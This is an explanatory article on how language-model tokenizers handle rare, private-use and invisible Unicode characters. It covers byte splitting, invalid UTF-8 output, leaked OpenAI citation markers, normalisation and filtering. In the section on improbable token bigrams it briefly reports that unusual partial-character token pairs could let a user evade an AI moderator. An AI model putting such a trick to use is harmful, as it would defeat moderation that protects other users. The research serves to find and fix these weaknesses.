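Few private-use or invisible characters have their own token, because a tokenizer's vocabulary is too small to include every character. Cook (2025), in *ChatGPT tokens and Unicode*, counted 100,256 tokens in GPT-3.5's tokenizer and 155,063 characters in Unicode, and many of those tokens are words or parts of words. A rare character therefore usually reaches the model as two, three or four tokens, each representing some of its bytes. To write the character, the model has to produce those tokens in the right order.

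### Reading a character in pieces

Cook published the splits for the snowman and the rocket below, and Firestone and colleagues the others. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 use the same tokenizer.)

| Character | Tokenizer | Tokens, as bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Cyrillic Г (U+0413) | Qwen3 | D0 93 |
| Devanagari अ (U+0905) | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | E0 A4 · 85 |
| Snowman (U+2603) | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | E2 98 · 83 |
| Rocket emoji (U+1F680) | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | F0 9F · 9A · 80 |
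| Multiocular o (U+A66E) | Gemma 3 | EA · 99 · AE |

The multiocular o, a letter from a single fifteenth-century manuscript, is probably the best guide to what happens to a private-use character. Gemma's tokenizer has no entry for the letter, so it uses one token per byte. Cook found that GPT-3.5's tokenizer needs two or three tokens for most characters up to U+FFFF, so it probably also splits the private-use character U+E200 (EE 88 80 in UTF-8).

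The model looks up a separate embedding for each byte token. The embedding for 80 can't contain much about rockets, since 80 is also the last byte of ∀, U+E200 and thousands of other characters, so later layers have to combine the bytes. If F0 9F 9A 80, the rocket emoji, often appeared near words about space travel, training will have linked the whole sequence with them. EE 88 80 has no such link unless the training text used U+E200 consistently. A model can learn that EE begins a private-use character, but its only other evidence of what the character means is the surrounding text.

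Large models get little practice at reading single bytes. According to Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *One Byte, One Token*, 99.4% of Chinese characters never reach Qwen3.8 27B that way. Zhang and colleagues then deleted every token from the model's vocabulary except the 256 single bytes and some special markers, which forced it to read and write everything one byte at a time. They measured its predictions in bits per byte, where lower is better and a blind guess scores 8. On Chinese web text the score rose from 0.78 to 3.02, and on English text from 0.59 to 4.43. The model was still doing much better than guessing, but far worse than before. (The scores reflect writing as well as reading, since the model could no longer produce most of the tokens it had learned to predict.)

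After further training on about 7 GB of text, the byte model had caught up on this measure. It was also better than the original at tasks that involve spelling, such as swapping two characters in a sentence. But it had lost some knowledge about Chinese characters. When asked which of four characters sounds the same as a given one, the original model was right 96.5% of the time and the byte model 57.5%. This knowledge was evidently tied to the characters' tokens, and much of it didn't carry over to their bytes.

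### When the tokenizer has no token for the input

Some input is lost during tokenization. Cook found that GPT-3.5's tokenizer turns every code point from U+D800 to U+DFFF into token 5809, which stands for the replacement character. These code points, called surrogates, have no meaning individually, but UTF-16 uses them in pairs to represent characters above U+FFFF. If a program cuts a text between the two surrogates of an emoji, the model receives the replacement token, which shows only that something unreadable was there.

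Firestone and colleagues write that a tokenizer can respond to input it can't represent by failing, dropping the input or replacing it. Replacing it is safest if the substitute has no other meaning. StarCoder2's tokenizer has no token for the byte F1, and Land and Bartolo found that it substitutes the end-of-text marker. That marker already has a meaning, because developers normally put it between unrelated documents in the training text. A model that receives it in the middle of a file may therefore treat the rest as a new document and ignore what came before, such as the first half of a function it should complete.

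This is unlikely to happen by accident. In UTF-8, the byte F1 begins only the code points from U+40000 to U+7FFFF, and Unicode hasn't assigned a character to any of them. Private-use characters never contain F1 either, so only corrupted or deliberately constructed text would trigger the fault. F1's rarity probably also explains why the token is missing, since the text used to build the vocabulary may never have contained the byte.

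### Familiar tokens in unfamiliar pairs

A model can also misread partial-character tokens that it has encountered many times. *Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons to expect this. Such a token can appear only next to tokens that supply its missing bytes, so the model learns it alongside a limited set of neighbours. The same bytes can also belong to unrelated characters, so the model depends on the neighbouring token to identify the character.

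To test the idea, they built pairs of tokens that fit together but that a model would hardly ever have received together. The first token ends with the beginning of a character, and the second begins with the rest of it. For example, one tokenizer splits サーミ能 into two tokens:

- サー followed by the bytes E3 83
- the byte 9F followed by 能

E3 83 9F is the Japanese letter ミ, which neither token contains in full.

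Turning such a pair into text and tokenizing it again doesn't always return the same two tokens, because the tokenizer's merge rules may split the text elsewhere. Jang and colleagues therefore tested each pair this way and kept only those that came back unchanged. Llama 3.1's vocabulary has 1,224 partial-character tokens, which form about 71,000 usable pairs, while Command R's has 2,956, which form almost 1.5 million. From the usable pairs, the researchers chose ones that mix writing systems because they assumed such text is very rare in training data.

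They also wanted to rule out under-training as the cause. They ranked each vocabulary using Land and Bartolo's embedding measures and took tokens only from the better-trained half. For each pair they made a comparison pair from complete tokens with nearly the same rank. They then gave the model four prompts, including a request to repeat the phrase exactly and a question about its meaning. A phrase counted as a failure only if the model couldn't reproduce it in response to any of the four. They tested 71 pairs on Mistral Nemo and 100 on each of the other models:

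| Model | Failures with partial-character pairs | Failures with complete-token pairs | Failures with the partial-character phrases, split differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 0% | 5% |
| Exaone 3.0 7.8B | 77% | 20% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 33% | 0% | 12% |
| Mistral Nemo | 73% | 1% | 1% |
| Command R | 49% | 8% | 55% |

The complete-token pairs are an imperfect control because they contain different text, and the matching didn't require them to mix writing systems as the test pairs did. The last column is better evidence because the text is the same. For this test, Jang and colleagues first split each phrase at character boundaries, so サーミ能 became サー, ミ and 能. The tokenizer never produces this sequence by itself, and it gives the model more tokens to reproduce. Llama and Mistral Nemo still made almost no mistakes, so the partial-character tokens must have caused nearly all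 their earlier failures.

The results for the other models are less clear. Exaone still failed on half of the phrases, so it seems to have trouble with the text itself. Command R did slightly worse than before. Jang and colleagues suggest that its much larger vocabulary may be responsible, but they couldn't establish the reason.

Jang and colleagues chose the pairs for being improbable, so these failure rates don't apply to ordinary text. But someone could use such a pair on purpose. The researchers give the example of a user who avoids moderation by picking a name that an AI moderator can't repeat.

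The tests didn't include private-use characters such as U+E200. The same weakness might affect them, since they also combine familiar bytes in an unfamiliar way. However, a single-byte token appears next to many different neighbours, so it probably depends less on any one of them than a token made of the byte 9F and the character 能 does.

### Writing a character byte by byte

When a model writes a character in several tokens, it can leave the character unfinished or combine bytes that don't belong together. Firestone and colleagues proved that a vocabulary can produce invalid UTF-8 if it contains even one token that isn't valid by itself, because the model could output only that token and stop. This applies to byte-fallback tokenizers too, since they have tokens for single bytes. The proof doesn't establish how often invalid output occurs.

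A replacement character can come from the program displaying the answer, even when the model made no mistake. Chat programs usually display an answer while the model is still writing it. If the program decodes each token as it arrives, the two parts of अ (E0 A4 and 85) are each invalid, although together they form the correct letter. Firestone and colleagues illustrate this with the opening words of the *Rigveda*, which GPT-4's tokenizer splits into twelve tokens. Decoding the first five and the last seven separately destroys the letter न, because its bytes are split between the two groups.

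Several popular programs for running language models, including vLLM and Hugging Face's TGI, had this bug. The usual fix is to wait until the newest token ends at a character boundary. SynCode, a program that makes a model's output follow a grammar, had a related fault because it checked whole characters. It crashed on all 100 examples in a test that asked for an emoji. After its developers switched to checking bytes, it didn't crash on any of them, and the model chose the right emoji in 62.

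Deleting invalid bytes joins the text on either side of them. Firestone and colleagues quote a warning from the Unicode standard that this can give the text a new meaning, which is especially dangerous in program code.

### How a model learns to write valid UTF-8

*Beyond Perplexity* (Moon, Oba and colleagues, 2026) tested how quickly a small model learns the rules of UTF-8. The model had 355 million parameters and was trained on 80 billion tokens of English, Japanese, Korean and Chinese. Its vocabulary had only 8,000 tokens, so it had to spell many characters in bytes, and 56% of the tokens in the Chinese text were single bytes. At 420 points during training, the researchers gave the model the first bytes of a character, usually two, and checked whether it continued with valid UTF-8.

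They used a score that gives partial credit for unfinished characters:

V = (b_c + p · b_i) / |B|

Here b_c is the number of bytes in complete characters, b_i is the number of bytes in the last character if it is unfinished, p is the fraction of that character the model has written, and |B| is the total number of bytes. As the model writes a three-byte character, the score rises from 0.33 to 0.67 to 1.

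This score stopped improving noticeably after about 4.2 billion tokens of training. The model's perplexity, a standard measure of how well it predicts text in general, levelled off after 2.1 billion. Learning to write valid characters therefore took about twice as long as learning to predict text.

The result comes from a single training run, and it holds only when no text precedes the character. When Moon and colleagues put the character in a sentence, valid output instead levelled off before perplexity did. Also, 4.2 billion tokens is only about 5% of this model's training, and large models now train on trillions. The delay is therefore unlikely to matter much for them, except perhaps for kinds of characters that rarely occur in their training text.

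The number of bytes in a character affected the small model's score more than the character's rarity did. By the end of training, the model scored 96% on common characters, 95% on rare ones and 87% on ones it had never encountered, almost all of which take four bytes. In a separate comparison of three-byte characters, it scored about as well on new ones as on common ones.

The model's training data contained only one four-byte character, an emoji of two hearts with the bytes F0 9F 92 95. When Moon and colleagues gave the model only the first byte of other four-byte characters, it wrote the two hearts in all 43 trials.

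Private-use characters from U+F0000 upwards also take four bytes, and they begin with F3 or F4. A large model's training data contains many emoji, which begin with F0, but F3 and F4 are much rarer. These characters may therefore be harder for a model to write than U+E200, though Moon and colleagues didn't test them.

### Valid but wrong

A model can write valid UTF-8 that encodes the wrong character. When a sentence called for a particular character and the researchers supplied its first bytes, the small model completed the character correctly only 60% of the time. In 51 of the failures, the model gave the correct remaining bytes, taken together, a higher probability than the bytes it wrote. This can happen because a model chooses one token at a time.

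Suppose that after the byte E3 the model gives 80 a probability of 0.5 and the correct byte, 83, a probability of 0.4, so it picks 80. If the best continuation after 80 has a probability of 0.2 and the correct one after 83 has 0.9, the whole wrong ending has a probability of 0.10 and the right one 0.36. In all 51 cases, the model followed each first byte with the same next byte: 80 after E3, 97 after EC and 9F after F0. It seems to have learned which byte most often comes next and written that one whatever the sentence was about.

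Moon and colleagues also tested ten open models with between 1 and 9 billion parameters. Nine of them scored at least 93% with partial credit. Under stricter scoring, which required every character to be complete and valid, scores ranged from 90% for Qwen3.5 9B to 1% for the smallest Gemma 3, with OLMo 2 7B at 28%. The strict scores probably exaggerate the problem, because the researchers measured them after five tokens, when a model may still be partway through a character.

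The larger models were surprisingly bad at completing the right character from its first bytes. Llama 2 7B managed it 33% of the time, but Qwen3.5 9B only 0.5%. Moon and colleagues' explanation is that models with small vocabularies are trained on byte tokens more often. The test is also unusual for a model like Qwen, which has a complete token for most common characters and would normally write that instead.

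A test by Zhang and colleagues is closer to ordinary use. They had the original Qwen3.8 27B copy 12,126 Chinese characters, including thousands of traditional and rare ones, in groups of 20, and then copy them all again in a different order. The model made only three mistakes, in at least two of which it wrote a look-alike of the right character, and it never produced invalid UTF-8. A large current model is very reliable, at least at copying.

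Zhang and colleagues used the most probable token at each step in that test. Random sampling is riskier for a model that writes every character in bytes, and in their byte model it could produce invalid UTF-8. They added a mask that blocks any byte that can't legally come next. For instance, after the first byte of a character, it allows only bytes from 80 to BF.

The mask itself caused invalid output in one configuration. The software started preparing each step before the previous one had finished, so the mask was always one byte behind. When the model had just begun a character, the mask still applied the rule for starting one and blocked the bytes needed to complete it. Even a working mask can't detect a wrong character if its bytes are valid.

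### OpenAI's citation markers

A private-use character can have a reliable meaning for a model if the developer trains the model to use it. OpenAI has done this with three characters that mark citations. OpenAI's *Citation Formatting*, a guide for developers, gives their functions:

| Character | Function | UTF-8 bytes |
|---|---|---|
| U+E200 | Opens a citation | EE 88 80 |
| U+E202 | Separates its parts | EE 88 82 |
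| U+E201 | Closes it | EE 88 81 |

To cite a file, the model writes U+E200, the word "cite", U+E202, a source name such as "turn0file1", and U+E201. The name refers to an item that one of the model's tools returned. The model can write another U+E202 to add a second source or a range of lines, such as "L8-L13". With OpenAI's own search tools, the company's software should then remove the citation from the answer and list its source separately as an annotation, which a developer's program can display as a link.

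OpenAI recommends the same characters to developers who build their own citation systems, because they "closely match the markers our models are trained on". It warns that unfamiliar formats cause more errors, particularly when the model does little reasoning or the task is complex.

Private-use characters suit this purpose because ordinary text rarely contains them. If OpenAI used square brackets instead, its software would have to distinguish citations from other bracketed text. But the meaning is specific to OpenAI, so another company's model can't be expected to treat U+E200 as the start of a citation. An OpenAI model might also misread a pasted document in which U+E200 is an icon or a letter from a rare script.

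### Why the markers leak into answers

Users sometimes find the remains of these citations in an answer. Many programs don't display the private-use characters, so only the ordinary letters and digits appear, as in "citeturn0search2turn0search4". Wikipedia's editors have known of such leftovers since February 2025 and treat "turn0search0" as a sign that someone has pasted text from ChatGPT, according to The Decoder's *Here's how to spot AI writing according to Wikipedia editors*.

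Developers have reported similar leaks on OpenAI's forum for every major version from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. In the thread *Unexpected citation markers appearing in text output when using File Search*, developers reported the problem with GPT-5, GPT-5 nano and GPT-5.1, and one found it much more common in GPT-5.1 than in GPT-5. In *Unexpected reference tokens appearing in assistant output*, another developer noticed it with GPT-5.2 and apparently more often with GPT-5.4. That developer's clients saw the markers in a working chatbot and took them for a system error. An August 2026 thread, *Streamed web_search citations leaking citation markers into text output*, concerns GPT-5.5.

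Telling the model not to write the markers helped only occasionally. In *Unexpected citations from native web search calls*, OpenAI replied that it had no confirmed prompt-only fix and advised developers to use the annotations.

Forum users suggested that the model fails to close the citation. After the source name, it should write U+E201, but it repeats the separator, U+E202, and then has to continue with another source. OpenAI's software doesn't find a complete citation, so it leaves the text in the answer. One user described the error as an outlined star in place of a refresh symbol, presumably because a font displayed the private-use characters as icons.

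The bytes make this explanation plausible. The three characters differ only in their last byte, so if the tokenizer splits them, the model begins each one the same way, and only the last token determines whether it has written a separator or a closing mark. The separator is probably also more frequent in training, because each citation has exactly one closing mark but at least one separator, plus another for every additional source or line range. If the model tended to write the most frequent next byte, like the small model that Moon and colleagues trained, it would sometimes write 82 where 81 belongs.

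Nobody from OpenAI confirmed this explanation in the threads. The tokenizer may encode each marker as a single token, in which case the shared bytes wouldn't matter. The model could still confuse the two markers, because either can correctly follow a source name.

The visible text of a leaked citation doesn't show whether the model wrote it correctly, because a correct citation of two sources leaves the same kind of string as one with a repeated separator. OpenAI's guide allows citations of two sources, and the developer who reported the GPT-5.5 leak gave an example that ends properly with U+E201. The model may therefore be writing correct citations that OpenAI's software sometimes fails to recognise. To find out, someone would have to collect leaked citations and check their code points.

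In at least one case, the software was clearly at fault. In June 2026, a developer posted a GPT-5.5 answer, with the code points written out, in the thread *File Citations bug in file_search citations using gpt-5.5*. All the citations were correct, but the list of annotations was empty. Others had the same problem with GPT-5.4. OpenAI staff confirmed the fault and fixed it. A forum user pointed out that OpenAI had changed its citation characters several times, and that the instructions to the model must always match what the software searches for.

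Requiring the answer in a fixed format may also cause these leaks. In a forum thread about missing web search citations, a developer ran the same code with two models and required answers to follow a template in JSON, a structured format that other programs can read. GPT-4.1 mini returned working links, but GPT-5 mini returned correctly written markers that the software hadn't converted. A developer with a different GPT-5 application saw leaks only when combining web search with a required format. Asking for JSON in ordinary words avoided the leaks, but the model then sometimes made formatting mistakes.

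Developers who write their own software to find the citations have to allow for malformed ones. OpenAI's example program looks for an opening mark and takes everything up to the next closing mark. If the model omits a closing mark, the program also takes in the sentences that follow and the next citation. It then rejects the whole passage, because ordinary sentences aren't valid source names, and leaves both citations in the text even though the second was correct. A program that doesn't allow an opening mark inside a citation would miss only the first.

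## What does Unicode normalisation change, and what does it leave alone?

Unicode can often encode the same visible text in several ways. The letter é can be a single character, U+00E9, or a plain "e" followed by U+0301, an accent that attaches to it. The two versions have different bytes (C3 A9 and 65 CC 81), so a tokenizer may split them differently and a model may handle one much better than the other. Normalisation replaces such variants with one standard version.

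### The four forms

The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) distinguishes canonical equivalence from compatibility equivalence. Canonically equivalent texts, such as the two versions of é, are the same text encoded differently and should always look the same. Compatibility-equivalent texts, such as ² and 2, share the same underlying characters but may look or behave differently.

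Unicode has four normalisation forms. NFC and NFD change only canonical variants, while NFKC and NFKD also change compatibility variants. The K stands for "compatibility", because C was taken by "composition". The forms ending in C join letters and accents into single characters where possible, and those ending in D separate them.

| Original | NFC | NFD | NFKC | NFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| é (U+00E9) | é | e + U+0301 | é | e + U+0301 |
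| ﬁ ligature (U+FB01) | ﬁ | ﬁ | f + i | f + i |
| Full-width ５ (U+FF15) | ５ | ５ | 5 | 5 |
| Superscript ² (U+00B2) | ² | ² | 2 | 2 |
| Long ſ (U+017F) | ſ | ſ | s | s |

The Vietnamese word "Việt" shows how the procedure works. Its third letter is an "e" with a circumflex above and a dot below. A writer can encode it as one character (U+1EC7), as ê plus a separate dot, as ẹ plus a separate circumflex, or as a plain "e" followed by the two marks in either order. To convert any of these five versions to NFC, a program takes three steps:

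1. It separates the letter into "e" and the two marks.
2. It puts the marks in a fixed order, with the dot before the circumflex.
3. It joins the "e" with the dot, and then the result with the circumflex, which gives U+1EC7.

For NFD, the program stops after the second step. Either form makes all five versions identical, but the letter takes three bytes in NFC and five in NFD. NFKC and NFKD work the same way, except that the first step also replaces compatibility variants.

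NFC doesn't always produce the shortest text. Unicode excludes certain characters in Indian scripts, Tibetan and Hebrew from the third step, which recombines letters with their marks. For instance, the Devanagari letter qa (U+0958) becomes the letter ka and a separate dot, even in NFC. Every normalisation form also replaces some other characters, such as the ohm sign, which becomes the Greek letter omega.

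Converting text to NFC usually changes very little, because much text is already in that form. The W3C, the web's standards body, recommends NFC for all content.

### What a model gains and loses

The full-width ５, common in East Asian text, is three bytes in UTF-8 (EF BC 95). NFKC turns it into the ordinary digit 5, which is very common in training data. It also turns "ﬁnal", copied with an "fi" ligature, into plain "final", the micro sign into the Greek mu, and thin and no-break spaces into ordinary spaces.

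Models sometimes produce such variants themselves. *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap* (Nemecek, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 report that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were putting narrow no-break spaces (U+202F) in long answers. People took them for a hidden watermark, but OpenAI called them a side effect of training. NFKC would replace them with ordinary spaces.

The same replacements can destroy meaning:

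| Original | After NFKC | Possible misreading |
|---|---|---|
| 2⁵ | 25 | Twenty-five instead of thirty-two |
| 10⁻³ | 10−3 | Seven instead of a thousandth |
| 1¼ | 11⁄4 | Eleven quarters instead of five |

A model can probably still recognise the equation of a circle in "x2 + y2 = r2" from the surrounding text. The original form of "25" is harder to recover because "25" is also an ordinary number. The Unicode Consortium warns that NFKC and NFKD "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text". It compares these forms to converting text to lower case, which helps with searching but can remove distinctions that matter.

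### Characters that no form changes

Private-use characters stay the same in all four normalisation forms because they have no public meaning that could make them equivalent to anything else. The Unicode Consortium has fixed this rule, and no private agreement can override it.

NFKC converts Unicode's "fi" ligature (U+FB01) to the separate letters "fi", but it doesn't change the private-use "fi" ligature (U+F001) found in some older fonts. Normalising text extracted from a folder of PDFs may therefore repair only some of the ligatures.

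Normalisation also leaves joiners and tag characters unchanged, because Unicode defines no decomposition for them. For example, every normalisation form keeps the six invisible tag characters in the flag of England emoji. Variation selectors also remain, because the Unicode Consortium requires the combinations that contain them to be stable under normalisation.

An invisible character can prevent normalisation. If a zero width joiner stands between an "e" and its accent, NFC can't combine the two into é. The combining grapheme joiner (U+034F), also invisible, exists partly to prevent such changes. Scholars can place it between two Hebrew marks to stop normalisation from reordering them.

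Normalisation doesn't merge letters from different scripts either, even if they look the same. The Cyrillic а (U+0430) remains distinct from the Latin a.

Normalisation doesn't help with rare tokens made of ordinary letters either. Plain English letters, digits and punctuation belong to ASCII, the first 128 code points, and every normalisation form leaves ASCII text unchanged. "useRalative" and " SolidGoldMagikarp" therefore reach the tokenizer as they were written. NFKC can even introduce a glitch token. It converts "ｆｏｒｔａｗｅｓｏｍｅ", written in full-width letters, to the ordinary spelling, which Qwen3.8's tokenizer encodes as one badly trained token.

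NFKC changes a few rare tokens. Gemma's vocabulary includes many under-trained tokens with the long s, which Land and Bartolo describe as an archaic German form of "s". One is an old spelling of "müssen" ("must"), which NFKC would change to the modern spelling if applied before tokenization.

A developer can write a custom rule for private-use characters. The Unicode Consortium permits private transformations as long as nobody calls them NFC or NFKC. SentencePiece, an open-source tokenizer from Google, accepts a file of replacements, and a line mapping F001 to 66 69 would turn the private-use ligature into "fi". This is safe only if the developer knows which font the text came from, because U+F001 is a musical note in Font Awesome.

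### What tokenizers do by default

Normalisation is a separate step before tokenization, so two tokenizers with the same vocabulary can handle it differently. The evidence for five of them varies in quality:

| Tokenizer | Normalisation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| SentencePiece, default setting | A variant of NFKC, with extra changes to spaces | Documentation |
| OpenAI's tiktoken | None | Documentation |
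| Qwen, first generation | NFC | Program code |
| Llama 3.2 | Probably not NFKC | Behaviour in a test |
| Gemma | Not NFKC | Vocabulary, and behaviour in a test |

According to SentencePiece's *Use custom normalization rule*, a developer can replace the default normalisation with plain NFKC, add a conversion to lower case, or turn normalisation off with a setting called "identity". Many models use SentencePiece, but they don't necessarily use its default.

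OpenAI calls the encoding in tiktoken "reversible and lossless", meaning that the tokens always decode to the original text. This isn't guaranteed when a tokenizer normalises its input, as the first-generation Qwen tokenizer does by converting text to NFC before encoding it.

Google built Gemma's tokenizer with SentencePiece but didn't keep the default NFKC normalisation. We can tell because the vocabulary includes tokens containing the long s (ſ), which NFKC would have replaced with an ordinary s before the tokenizer could learn them.

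For Llama, the evidence comes from *TokSuite*, in which Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) trained 14 models that differed only in their tokenizers, then asked them questions written in decorative Unicode characters such as circled letters. NFKC turns many of these into plain letters. The model with the tokenizer of XGLM, an older multilingual model that uses NFKC, did well. The models with the tokenizers of Llama 3.2, Gemma 2, Qwen3 and GPT-4o did badly, so those tokenizers almost certainly don't apply NFKC. The test can't show whether they apply NFC, because NFC leaves decorative letters unchanged.

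### Text that decoding can't restore

If a tokenizer normalises a text, the model never receives the original, and decoding the tokens gives the normalised version. Altıntaş and colleagues point out that XGLM's tokenizer can't represent or generate much of the Unicode formatting that people use. A user who asks such a model to copy "2⁵" will get "25" at best.

NFC causes smaller losses, but they can be hard to notice. Suppose an AI agent has to edit a file containing "5 Å", written with the angstrom sign (U+212B). NFC changes that sign to the Swedish letter Å (U+00C5) in the text the agent receives, but the file stays the same. When the agent tries to replace "5 Å", the editing program compares bytes and finds no match. The failure is difficult to explain because the agent's request and the file look identical on screen.

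Some Chinese characters have the same problem. Unicode includes compatibility versions of them, which people may need for a particular written form, but even NFC replaces these with the standard characters. To preserve the difference, the Unicode Consortium defines 1,002 combinations of a standard character and a variation selector. Normalisation leaves these combinations intact, but they work only if the person who prepared the text used them.

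A program can avoid most of these problems by keeping the original text and giving the model a normalised copy. It still has to match the model's answer to the right place in the original, which is harder when normalisation has changed the number of characters.

### When training and use don't match

Developers process text when they build the vocabulary, when they train the model and when people use it. If the processing differs between any two of these stages, the model can receive unfamiliar input.

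Land and Bartolo found that GPT-2's tokens for the tab, the carriage return and every other ASCII control character except the line break look untrained. They suspect that a mismatch in normalisation is the cause. None of the four Unicode normalisation forms changes a tab, so the mismatch would have to come from some other cleaning step.

Mistral's models may have a similar problem. Most of their under-trained tokens are groups of punctuation marks ending in a carriage return, such as a closing bracket and semicolon at the end of a line of code. The text used to build the vocabulary presumably contained many Windows files, while the model's training text contained few or had its line endings converted. A programmer who pastes code from a Windows file could still send the model these tokens.

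Unicode's normalisation forms can cause the same kind of mismatch. If a developer applies NFKC to the training text but not to prompts, full-width digits and ligatures reach the model as byte sequences that were rare in its training text. If the developer applies NFKC only to prompts, the tokens are familiar, but the prompts lose distinctions the model learned in training. For example, the model may have learned to interpret 2⁵ as a power, but it receives "25". Applying NFC only to prompts is less risky, because most of the training text was probably already in NFC.

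Normalisation can also leave tokens unused. The first Qwen tokenizers combined NFC with a vocabulary based on OpenAI's. If that vocabulary includes a token containing the ohm sign, the token is unreachable, because NFC turns the sign into omega before tokenization.

SentencePiece reduces the risk of a mismatch by storing the normalisation rule in the same file as the vocabulary, so loading the file also loads the rule. A developer who moves the tokenizer to other software has to reproduce the rule. Hugging Face's *Normalizers*, the documentation for a widely used tokenizer library, describes a step that imitates the cleaning in SentencePiece's original translation software. This step removes control characters and tidies spaces, so it does more than any of the four Unicode forms. An ordinary NFKC function may also give different results from SentencePiece's version, which doesn't implement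 all of NFKC.

Two programs can also normalise the same text differently if they use different versions of Unicode. The Unicode Consortium guarantees the same result only for characters that both versions include. This is rarely a concern for established scripts.

Joining texts is a more common source of errors, because two normalised texts don't always form a normalised text. If one piece ends in "e" and the next begins with a separate accent, each piece is in NFC, but the combined text isn't. A program that builds prompts from several pieces should normalise the finished prompt, or at least the places where the pieces meet.

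Land and Bartolo advise developers to process text identically at all three stages, taking particular care with carriage returns and with special markers that appear as ordinary text. They also suggest looking for under-trained tokens after a small training run, when processing mistakes are still easy to fix.

### Measured effects on models

The clearest measured benefit is for decorative text. Altıntaş and colleagues calculated how much of its accuracy each model lost when they changed the questions:

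loss = (accuracy on plain questions − accuracy on changed questions) / accuracy on plain questions

The average loss from decorative characters was 0.53, the largest for any kind of change tested. The model with XGLM's tokenizer lost only 0.11. A model that answers 80% of the plain questions correctly would drop to about 38% with a loss of 0.53, and to about 71% with a loss of 0.11.

XGLM's tokenizer also differs from the others in its vocabulary and how it splits text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of NFKC. But if one of those differences explained XGLM's advantage, it should also have done well with other changes, such as spelling mistakes, missing accents and scientific notation. Averaged over the ten other columns of results, it lost about 0.23, slightly more than the overall average of 0.21, so NFKC is the most likely explanation. The test used decorative text only in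 English, and the models had about a billion parameters, so the benefit could be smaller in today's leading models.

Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026) give the best evidence on NFC in *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*. They trained models with 54 tokenizers, each using NFC, NFD or no normalisation, and tested them on 31 languages. They scored each model's predictions in bits per byte (lower is better). NFC slightly improved the average score in all three controlled comparisons. In two of them, the improvement was larger than they would expect from retraining from a different random starting point.

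This average is a poor guide to any one language because, as Meister and colleagues point out, a change of tokenizer can help some languages and harm others while barely changing the average. A model that predicts text slightly better also won't necessarily give better answers. No published study seems to have compared accuracy on practical tasks with and without normalisation, language by language.

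Normalisation can also distort scores measured in bits per byte. Suppose a model needs 6 bits to predict é. The score is 3 bits per byte in NFC, where the letter takes two bytes, and 2 bits per byte in NFD, where it takes three. The NFD score looks better although the prediction is the same. Meister and colleagues therefore recommend always dividing by the length of the original text.

The effect of NFKC probably varies between languages because Unicode has far more compatibility variants for some scripts than for others. Nemecek and colleagues counted the possible substitutes for each character in 40 language varieties, weighted by how often people use the character. In most languages written in the Latin alphabet, compatibility variants offered as much choice as if every character had at least eight interchangeable forms, so NFKC can change a lot in decorative English text. Arabic also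 has many variants, but the scripts of languages such as Hindi and Bengali have almost none for NFKC to replace. Unicode added most of these variants to support older character sets and mathematical notation, which rarely included Indian letters.

Rules written for a particular script may help more. *Multilingual Tokenization through the Lens of Indian Languages* (2025) tested such rules on 17 languages. One rule replaces a sign for a nasal sound with the matching nasal consonant, so that a word with two accepted spellings is always written the same way. The rules modestly but consistently reduced the number of tokens per word across languages and vocabulary sizes. Text with fewer tokens takes less computation to process, but the reduction doesn't show that a model understands the text better.

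*The African Language Tax* (2026) suggests that a mismatch between NFC and NFD could have a much larger effect, doubling the number of tokens in scripts with many accents. It proposes testing this on Arabic script and on Ge'ez, the script of Amharic. Ge'ez is unlikely to show the effect, because Unicode encodes each of its syllables as a single character that NFD does not split. Vietnamese would be a better test, since many of its letters carry two marks.

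## Which characters should be filtered out, and what does it cost?

Normalisation leaves private-use and invisible characters in place, so a developer who doesn't want them to reach a model has to filter them. A filter can reject the whole input, delete the character, replace it with a placeholder such as U+FFFD, map it to a known equivalent, or write out its code point in ordinary letters and digits.

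### Five policies applied to one sentence

Suppose a user copies this item from a Word document into a chat:

• Ask the 👩‍💻 what *mi-khāham* means.

The bullet is the Symbol font's private-use character U+F0B7, the emoji contains a joiner (U+200D), and *mi-khāham* ("I want") contains a non-joiner (U+200C) in Persian script. If a filter targets private-use characters and both kinds of joiner, the policies give these results (with the Persian word in Latin letters):

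| Policy | Bullet | Persian word | Emoji |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject the input | No text | No text | No text |
| Delete | Nothing | mikhāham | 👩💻 |
| Replace with a placeholder | � | mi�khāham | 👩�💻 |
| Map to an equivalent | • (U+2022) | No equivalent, so unchanged | No equivalent, so unchanged |
| Write the code point | [U+F0B7] | mi[U+200C]khāham | 👩[U+200D]💻 |

Rejecting the input can't change its meaning, but the user may not know what to fix, because the text looks normal on screen. A useful error message would have to give the position and code point of each unwanted character.

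Deletion gives the most readable result here. Many Persian speakers type *mi-khāham* without the non-joiner anyway, and a model can probably guess what a woman emoji followed by a laptop emoji means. But nobody can tell from the result that anything is missing, and deletion can change a word's meaning. The Persian for "a letter" (*nāme-i*) contains a non-joiner, and without it the same letters spell "names of" (*nāmhā-ye*).

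A placeholder shows that a character was removed, but it replaces three different characters with the same symbol. It also disrupts the Persian word more than deletion does.

Mapping works best for the bullet, provided the developer knows which font the text came from. It can't help with the joiners, which have no visible equivalent.

Replacing a character with its code point preserves the most information, because a program can later turn "[U+200C]" back into the character. But each character becomes eight, and the model may copy the notation into its answer. The program also needs a way to distinguish converted characters from "[U+200C]" typed by a user as ordinary text.

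No policy suits all three characters, so a filter needs different rules for different classes.

### Noncharacters and control codes

Noncharacters are the easiest class to deal with. They exist for programs' internal use, so filtering them out does not harm ordinary text. The Unicode Consortium suggests replacing noncharacters in outside input with U+FFFD, and advises against deleting them. Rejecting a long document because of one noncharacter would be excessive, since noncharacters are valid in Unicode text.

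Some programs rely on noncharacters when they pass text between their own parts. The Unicode Consortium therefore says that general text tools shouldn't arbitrarily discard them. A developer can avoid breaking these programs by replacing noncharacters only where outside text enters the system.

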